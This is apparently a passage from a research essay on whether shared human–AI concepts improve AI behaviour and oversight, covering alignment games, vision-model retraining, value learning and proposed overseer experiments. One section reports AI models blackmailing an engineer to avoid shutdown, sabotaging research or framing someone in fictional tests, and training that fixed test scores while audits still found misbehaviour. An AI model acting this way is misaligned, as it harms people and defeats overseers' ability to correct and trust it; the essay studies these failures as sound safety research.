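A tangram game has a right answer, so partners soon notice a misunderstanding. But someone who asks for a "clearer" report or a "more engaging" design may see that the result is wrong without knowing which part of the request the model understood differently. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) proposes that people and models discuss how to interpret the request instead of correcting one output after another.

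They start from how someone arrives at a reading of a word for a particular task. The reading draws on the situation, the person's own goals and limits, and what they already know. The person notices some features, recalls similar cases, works out what matters and imagines how the result would be used. They may go through this cycle several times. The outcome is a situated conceptual frame:

F = (A, V, v, R, C, O, W, CF)

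Suppose a curator asks a model to make a museum leaflet "accessible". In this invented example, the two frames might be:

| Part of the frame | Curator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A: relevant attributes | Type size, contrast | Vocabulary, sentence length |
| V: possible values | From small grey type to large black type | From specialist to everyday words |
| v: preferred values | 18-point black type | Everyday words, short sentences |
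| R: relations | Larger type leaves room for fewer words | Simpler words need more explanation |
| C: constraints | It must fit on one sheet | Every fact must stay |
| O: aim | People with low vision can read it | People new to the subject can follow it |
| W: importance | Legibility matters more than detail | Detail matters more than appearance |
| CF: broader framing | Disability access | Public education |

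Subramonyam and colleagues define conceptual misalignment as the task-relevant differences between two such frames, so the frames needn't become identical. A small disagreement about a safety requirement may need repair, while a large one about background associations may not.

### Repairing "accessible"

An alignment game is a series of moves that expose and repair such differences. Some moves change the information available, others change how the partner reasons about it, and others edit the frame directly. The curator and the model might proceed as follows:

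1. The model returns 800 words of plain English in 9-point grey type. The curator replies that the leaflet still isn't accessible.
2. Instead of rewriting it, the model lists what it took "accessible" to cover. The curator sees that type size and contrast are missing.
3. She adds information about the situation: many visitors have low vision, and the gallery is dim.
4. She guides the model's reasoning by asking it to imagine one of these visitors holding the leaflet. The model points out that glossy paper would reflect the spotlights, which she hadn't considered.
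5. She edits the frame by asking for 18-point type and a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1, and by putting legibility ahead of detail.
6. Doubling the type size quadruples the space each word takes up, so the sheet now holds about 200 words. The model can no longer keep every fact, and asks which ones matter most. She keeps the practical information and moves the history to an audio guide.
7. To check the repair, both separately judge something they haven't discussed, a floor plan that marks two routes in red and green. Both reject it because some visitors can't tell the colours apart.

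They can stop there, even if they still disagree about whether "Palaeolithic" is too difficult a word. If the model had approved the floor plan because its labels were simple, they would have had another difference to repair. The game also changed both frames, since the curator now thinks about paper. They also kept the plain wording, which a vague request to "try again" could have lost.

Subramonyam and colleagues haven't tested the framework with users. They developed it from earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to problems that users had reported with three existing systems. One was a quiz generator that had trouble identifying what to focus on in a textbook. They suggest letting teachers see and edit what the system counts as "important", but acknowledge that a difference in concepts may not have caused the problem. An experiment could compare these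 moves with ordinary prompting by counting the corrections people need on a first task and a later one.

The frame that a model displays is also only a working summary, and Subramonyam and colleagues recognise that it may not describe what produces the model's output. If the curator changed the contrast in the displayed frame and the next leaflet still had the same grey type, the frame would be useless for repair, however sensible it looked.

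### A model that teaches its own concepts

In agentic interpretability, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model teaches a person how it classifies things. It takes the initiative over several turns, keeps track of what the person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model more accurately. For example, a chess model could find out that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, then choose puzzles and explanations to suit.

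Their test of understanding is whether the person can predict how the model will classify new cases. If x is a question and y an answer to it, the model's concept is a function f that assigns a label:

c = f(x, y)

The label could be "good answer". After the conversation, the person predicts the labels for new questions and answers, and the score is how often those predictions match the model's own labels. When the model's labels are unavailable, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a related task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

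This test works even if the model's explanation of its own behaviour is wrong, as such explanations often are. Suppose a model's explanation is that it prefers clear answers, but it always picks the longer one. The learner then predicts its choice in 40 pairs of answers. The clearer answer is the longer one in 20 pairs and the shorter one in the other 20. A learner who believed the explanation would get the first 20 right and the rest wrong. The score of 50 per cent would reveal the problem, but the same learner would score 100 per cent on a test with only the first 20 pairs.

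The score also needs a baseline, because someone who always predicts the model's most common label can do well without having learned anything. Learners should therefore take a similar test before the conversation, and a control group should study the same examples but have no conversation.

Kim and colleagues present hypothetical examples, not results. They expect experiments to be expensive and hard to repeat, because each person's replies change what the model does next. They suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, though the goal is still to teach people. They also propose questioning a model while altering its internal workings, and comparing its explanations with the effects of each change. This might expose some deception, but the method otherwise relies on the model being cooperative.

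### When agreement is only apparent

The curator and the model can end their conversation in agreement even if the model still judges every leaflet as it did before. A fluent model can repeat her definition and promise to follow it without doing so. Laskowski's pairs show that even people's words can converge without their categories converging. The curator could also give way, if the model's account of "accessible" sounds so reasonable that she forgets what she wanted.

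This objection means the conversation itself can't prove that the curator and the model agree, but they still might. One check is to give the model a wrong summary, such as "So a leaflet is accessible if it's free?" A model that accepts this is going along with the curator rather than keeping to a shared meaning. Another check is for the curator and the model to judge new cases separately. Comparing these with her judgements from before the conversation would show which of them had moved towards the other.

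Some of their answers would match by luck, so the number of matches means little by itself. As with Wang and colleagues' mismatched pairs, the curator's judgements could be compared with those of a second copy of the model that had discussed "accessible" with a different client. If the second copy agreed with her just as often, her own conversation would have added nothing to what the model already assumed. Wang and colleagues did not study pairs of a person and a model, but they describe doing so as the direct next step.

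## Whether closer agreement on concepts improves behaviour and oversight

If the curator and the model come to share a concept of "accessible", the model's next leaflets should be easier to read. Most research so far has measured only agreement. To find out whether agreement is useful, researchers have to increase it and then measure something else, such as how well a system handles unfamiliar cases. They have done this most thoroughly with pictures.

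### Retraining vision models on human judgements

An ordinary image classifier may represent lizards as close to plants and fruit because the pictures share a texture, colour or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals. Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues tried to correct such differences in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025). They used the odd-one-out task, in which people or models pick the least similar of three pictures.

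The obvious approach would be to train models directly on people's answers. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain why this fails. The THINGS dataset contains millions of answers but only a few thousand images, and powerful models quickly overfit to those images and forget many of their earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took a large vision model, kept it fixed, and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce people's answers, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" made the human choice for 61.7 per cent of new THINGS triples, close to the ceiling of 66.7 per cent.
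2. They used the teacher as a stand-in for people. They sorted about a million photographs from the public collection ImageNet into clusters, drew triples in which two pictures were usually more closely related than the third, and recorded how probable the teacher found each answer. This produced millions of artificial judgements.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", until the students' probabilities came close to the teacher's.

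To check the result, the researchers collected new human answers for three kinds of triple. The table shows how often the models agreed with the human majority.

| Kind of triple | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

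Agreement rose most for broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. The students also became uncertain about the same triples as people. For the broad triples, their uncertainty correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer, up from at most 0.18 before retraining.

The researchers then tested the students on skills they hadn't been trained in. The students learned new categories from a single labelled picture per category, using ten datasets that included birds, flowers and scenes. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The students also did better when the test pictures showed different subgroups from the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, every student improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

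Agreement plausibly caused some of these gains, since a model that groups animals together whatever the background would probably rely less on snow. But the gains were measured by comparing each student with its own earlier version, and retraining also passed on what a large and capable teacher had learned about a million pictures. The most informative comparison would be with a student that learned from the same teacher before that teacher was adjusted to human answers, because the human judgements would then be the only difference.

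All the tests also used human categories as the right answers, which should favour models that group things as people do. Those models might have no advantage in chess or in predicting how proteins fold.

### Why more agreement isn't always better

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, had earlier predicted that models with very high or very low agreement would learn new things from few examples more easily than models in between. Their argument treats learning as a conversation. A teacher sees a new object and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is more like a wolf than a truck. The student works out where the object belongs in its own arrangement, where a share ε of the teacher's answers are false. The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C, where:

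C = 1 + ε × log₂ ε + (1 − ε) × log₂(1 − ε)

| Share of answers that are false for the student | Answers needed, compared with a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees with the teacher 90 per cent of the time can learn as quickly as one that disagrees 10 per cent of the time, provided it knows to reverse every answer.

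Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this U-shaped pattern in 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The next table gives the average accuracy of the five models that agreed most with people, the five closest to average agreement and the five that agreed least.

| Test pictures | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
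| Natural photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from few examples followed the same pattern. The distance between a model's agreement with people and the average predicted about 20 per cent of the variance in how well models learned from one example, after allowing for how well each model classified ordinary pictures. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had compared.

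These correlations are between models that differ in many other ways. For example, every model in the BEiT family had very low agreement but learned well from few examples, so something else about BEiT's design could explain part of the left side of the U. The analysis also measured distance from the average model, whereas the theory puts the low point at 50 per cent agreement. A vision model that reversed most human judgements would be very strange, so the models with the lowest agreement probably succeeded for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

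Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high agreement is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The retraining experiment is better evidence of sufficiency than their own data, because it raised agreement within the same models. But their data suggest that a modest increase in agreement from a low starting point might make a model worse.

### Learning what people value

The same two researchers make a stronger claim about values in an overview, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* They accept that quick learning is possible with low agreement, but call agreement a "prerequisite" for value alignment. They rely partly on the maze experiments with a pink and a yellow goal, and partly on *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023).

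Wynn and colleagues imagine a household robot that steals some candy and gets a telling-off. It should conclude that stealing other things is wrong too, without having to try. Whether it does so depends on which actions it treats as similar. In the simplest version of their model, the robot has feedback on two unrelated actions, and its prediction for a new one is:

predicted score = similarity to action 1 × score of action 1 + similarity to action 2 × score of action 2

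Suppose a robot's feedback was −30 for stealing candy and +30 for carrying a neighbour's shopping, and it is now considering taking a stranger's bicycle. If it judges how similar this is to those two actions as a person would, perhaps 0.8 and 0.1, it predicts a score of −21 and leaves the bicycle alone. If it groups actions by how much lifting they involve, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, it predicts +12 from the same feedback and takes the bicycle.

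The researchers first ran more than 2,300 simulations. They gave a learning program a table of similarities between 50 actions, calculated from the actions' true moral scores, and then corrupted the table by replacing some of those scores with random ones. The more they corrupted it, the more immoral actions the program took while learning. With enough corruption, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. The simulations provide little evidence about human concepts, because the uncorrupted table was calculated from the same scores the program had to learn.

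The researchers then used 50 short descriptions of real actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. Twenty language models produced their own tables of similarities. For each table, a learning program got feedback on 25 actions and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Programs with more human-like tables took fewer immoral actions in both phases.

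Wynn and colleagues repeated this with ratings of ten qualities, including honesty and fairness. The pattern held for every quality except difficulty, where more human-like tables had no significant effect on choices among new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. As a control, they rewarded the program for choosing actions with longer descriptions. A table based on length helped with that task but not with human values, so human-like similarities aren't better for every task.

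This is good evidence that values depend on concepts, because the program received only a table from each language model. A model's general ability could help only by making the table better. The main weakness is that people who compare two crimes may partly be comparing how wrong the crimes are, so the human-like tables may already have contained some of the values. Another limitation is that all the ratings came from English speakers in the United States.

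But "prerequisite" is too strong. The program that ignored similarity could still learn what people valued by trying one action after another, although it would do more harm while learning and would have no information about actions it hadn't tried. Wynn and colleagues themselves describe agreement only as helpful, not as sufficient.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Unlike these programs, language models increasingly have to act on their own in complicated situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved after different kinds of training.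 The tests gave it opportunities to commit blackmail or sabotage, or to frame someone for a crime.

| Training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and gives ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
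| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

In all the training examples with similar dilemmas, the AI resisted temptation. The researchers produced the versions with reasons by telling the model to be transparent, respect rules and acknowledge uncertainty while it wrote the examples, then deleted those instructions before training. Some comparisons gave similar results when every set was the same size, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

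The advice examples resemble the test less, because a user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Yet they matched the result of the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

The researchers also used separate automated audits to look for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test results but not the audit results, so the test no longer detects a problem that is still there. However, the model that had learned to give advice improved on an older version of the audits.

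In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of these concerned blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from the constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026, when it wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found poor generalization when they trained on similar dilemmas. Their better results show that some training does carry over to new situations, at least for the older and smaller models they mainly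 studied.

### Concepts or training data?

Nobody measured whether the model's concepts had changed. It may have learned a better concept of, say, coercion from the reasons and a narrower one from the bare examples, which would explain why advice about a copyright dispute could make blackmail less likely. But several details suggest that its concepts weren't the main problem.

Before the extra training, models that chose blackmail often recognised it as such. One wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead because the stakes were high. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A new name shouldn't change what the model counts as sabotage, but it might well change which character the model plays, which is how Kutasov and colleagues explain the result. They think that when safety training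 doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human writing about AI, including science fiction.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude learned from human text. If that is right, the training mostly changed what the model did with concepts it already had. The model's answers about itself fit this reading too. Even after training on the constitution, it answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, so it could know the principles without fully adopting them.

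Better data is another possible explanation. The rewritten answers were better in many ways at once, and the researchers found that variety helped even when it had no obvious connection to ethics. Adding descriptions of software tools that the model never needed, for example, made safety training more effective. Training can also generalise well without teaching principles. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measured failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. The agents were trying to improve scores on several safety tests at once, and nobody asked them to bring a model's concepts closer to people's.

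Lindsey's statement is even harder to interpret. Training could generalise poorly because the model learned too narrow a concept, or because it learned the right concept but applies it only in situations that resemble its training. Either would produce good behaviour in familiar settings and bad behaviour elsewhere.

The work on vision measured agreement and image recognition, while the work on language models measured conduct but not agreement. Researchers could connect the two with one more measurement, by asking a language model to sort new cases before and after training. For example, the model could judge whether someone who refuses to finish a repair until a colleague drops a complaint is coercing that colleague. If training brought the model's judgements closer to people's, and its behaviour improved mainly in the kinds of case where it had previously disagreed with them, the training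 probably worked by changing its concepts. If its agreement with people stayed the same, the improvement in behaviour must have another cause.

### What each claim predicts

Different results would count against the claims about values, conduct and oversight.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values depend on concepts | A system misjudges what people want mainly where its concepts differ from theirs, and correcting the concepts reduces those errors without new information about values | Systems with distorted concepts learn people's values just as safely, from just as little feedback |
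| Higher agreement improves conduct in new situations | Raising agreement improves behaviour in cases that training left out, and more than equally long training that leaves agreement unchanged | The other training helps as much, or agreement rises and behaviour stays the same |
| Enriched human concepts improve oversight | People who learn a model's concepts predict its behaviour and find its faults better than people who spend the same time on ordinary descriptions | Ordinary descriptions work as well, or people get better at predicting the model but worse at finding its faults |

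The claim about values has the best support so far. In the maze simulations and in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, systems made more errors about values when the researchers gave them the wrong picture of how people see things. The results would be more convincing with a larger set of actions, and with similarity ratings from people who hadn't been thinking about right and wrong.

Testing whether closer agreement on concepts improves behaviour requires an experiment that changes a model's concepts without showing it how to behave. Researchers could train one copy of a language model to distinguish coercion from acceptable pressure, using people's answers as the standard and giving no advice about what to do. A second copy would get the same amount of training on an unrelated distinction, such as formal and informal writing. Both would then face unfamiliar dilemmas in which coercion would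 help them reach a goal. If the first copy behaved better, agreement about coercion would be the likely reason. If it sorted cases better but used coercion just as often, it would have learned the concept without giving it more weight in its decisions.

A poor result for one concept wouldn't refute the general claim, because the model might already have had that concept. The researchers should therefore choose concepts on which the model and people initially disagree. They should also include cases where firm pressure is acceptable, to check that the sorting lessons didn't just make the model suspicious of every request.

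### A test with overseers

Nobody has yet shown that learning a machine's concepts makes someone better at overseeing it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves weren't supervising anything.

A suitable test would use a model whose mistakes experts can confirm, such as one that reviews code for security holes. Researchers would first find a concept that the model has and people don't. To confirm that the model uses it, they would strengthen and weaken the concept and check that the model's verdicts change. Then they would randomly assign professional code reviewers to two groups.

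The concept group would study the model's verdicts sorted by that concept, practise recognising it and get feedback. The description group would spend the same time on the same verdicts, unsorted, along with a plain account of the model's habits. Specialists who had seen all the same evidence would write this account and make it as useful as they could, because almost any new concept would look valuable compared with a careless description.

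Both groups would then predict the model's verdicts on new programs. They would also examine other verdicts, half of them wrong, and decide which to reject. The researchers would have to determine the correct answers independently of the model. They would count the correct verdicts each group rejected as well as the wrong ones it caught, since a reviewer who rejects every verdict catches all the wrong ones.

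| Concept group's predictions | Concept group's fault-finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The concept helped people oversee the model |
| Better | Same or worse | People learned to judge as the model does, including its errors |
| Same | Better | The lessons helped in some other way, perhaps by making people more careful |
| Same | Same | The plain account was enough, or this concept was a poor choice |

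Without the second task, the researchers could mistake the outcome in the second row for a success.

### How many judgements it would take

Suppose the description group is right 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers want to know whether the concept group reaches 70 per cent. They use the usual two-sided test, which has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of judgements per group:

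n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

Each group therefore has to make about 350 independent judgements. With 50 per group, roughly the number of puzzles the four grandmasters attempted in each round, the chance of detecting the improvement would be about 18 per cent. Detecting an improvement from 60 to 65 per cent would take nearly 1,470 judgements per group.

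"Independent" is the difficult part, because one reviewer's answers tend to be alike. A good reviewer gets most of them right and a tired one gets many wrong. If each person makes m judgements and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of r, the researchers have to multiply the total by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

If each reviewer makes 20 judgements and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 353 judgements needed in each group then become about 1,024, which requires 52 reviewers per group. The programs should vary as well, because thousands of judgements about the same ten programs could show that the concept helps with those ten but give little evidence about whether it helps with others.

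An improvement of ten points might also matter less in practice than in the experiment, where half the verdicts are wrong. Suppose only 1 verdict in 100 is wrong. A reviewer who judges 60 per cent of both good and bad verdicts correctly would reject about 67 verdicts for every one that was actually wrong. At 70 per cent, the number would fall to about 43, which is a real reduction, but most rejections would still be mistaken.

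Automatic monitoring could be an alternative to teaching overseers new concepts. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal workings directly. Once researchers have found a concept inside a model, they may be able to build an alarm that goes off whenever the model uses it. A third group of reviewers could test this approach by working with the plain account and such an alarm. If they did as well as the concept group, finding the concept would have improved oversight, but teaching it to people would have added nothing.
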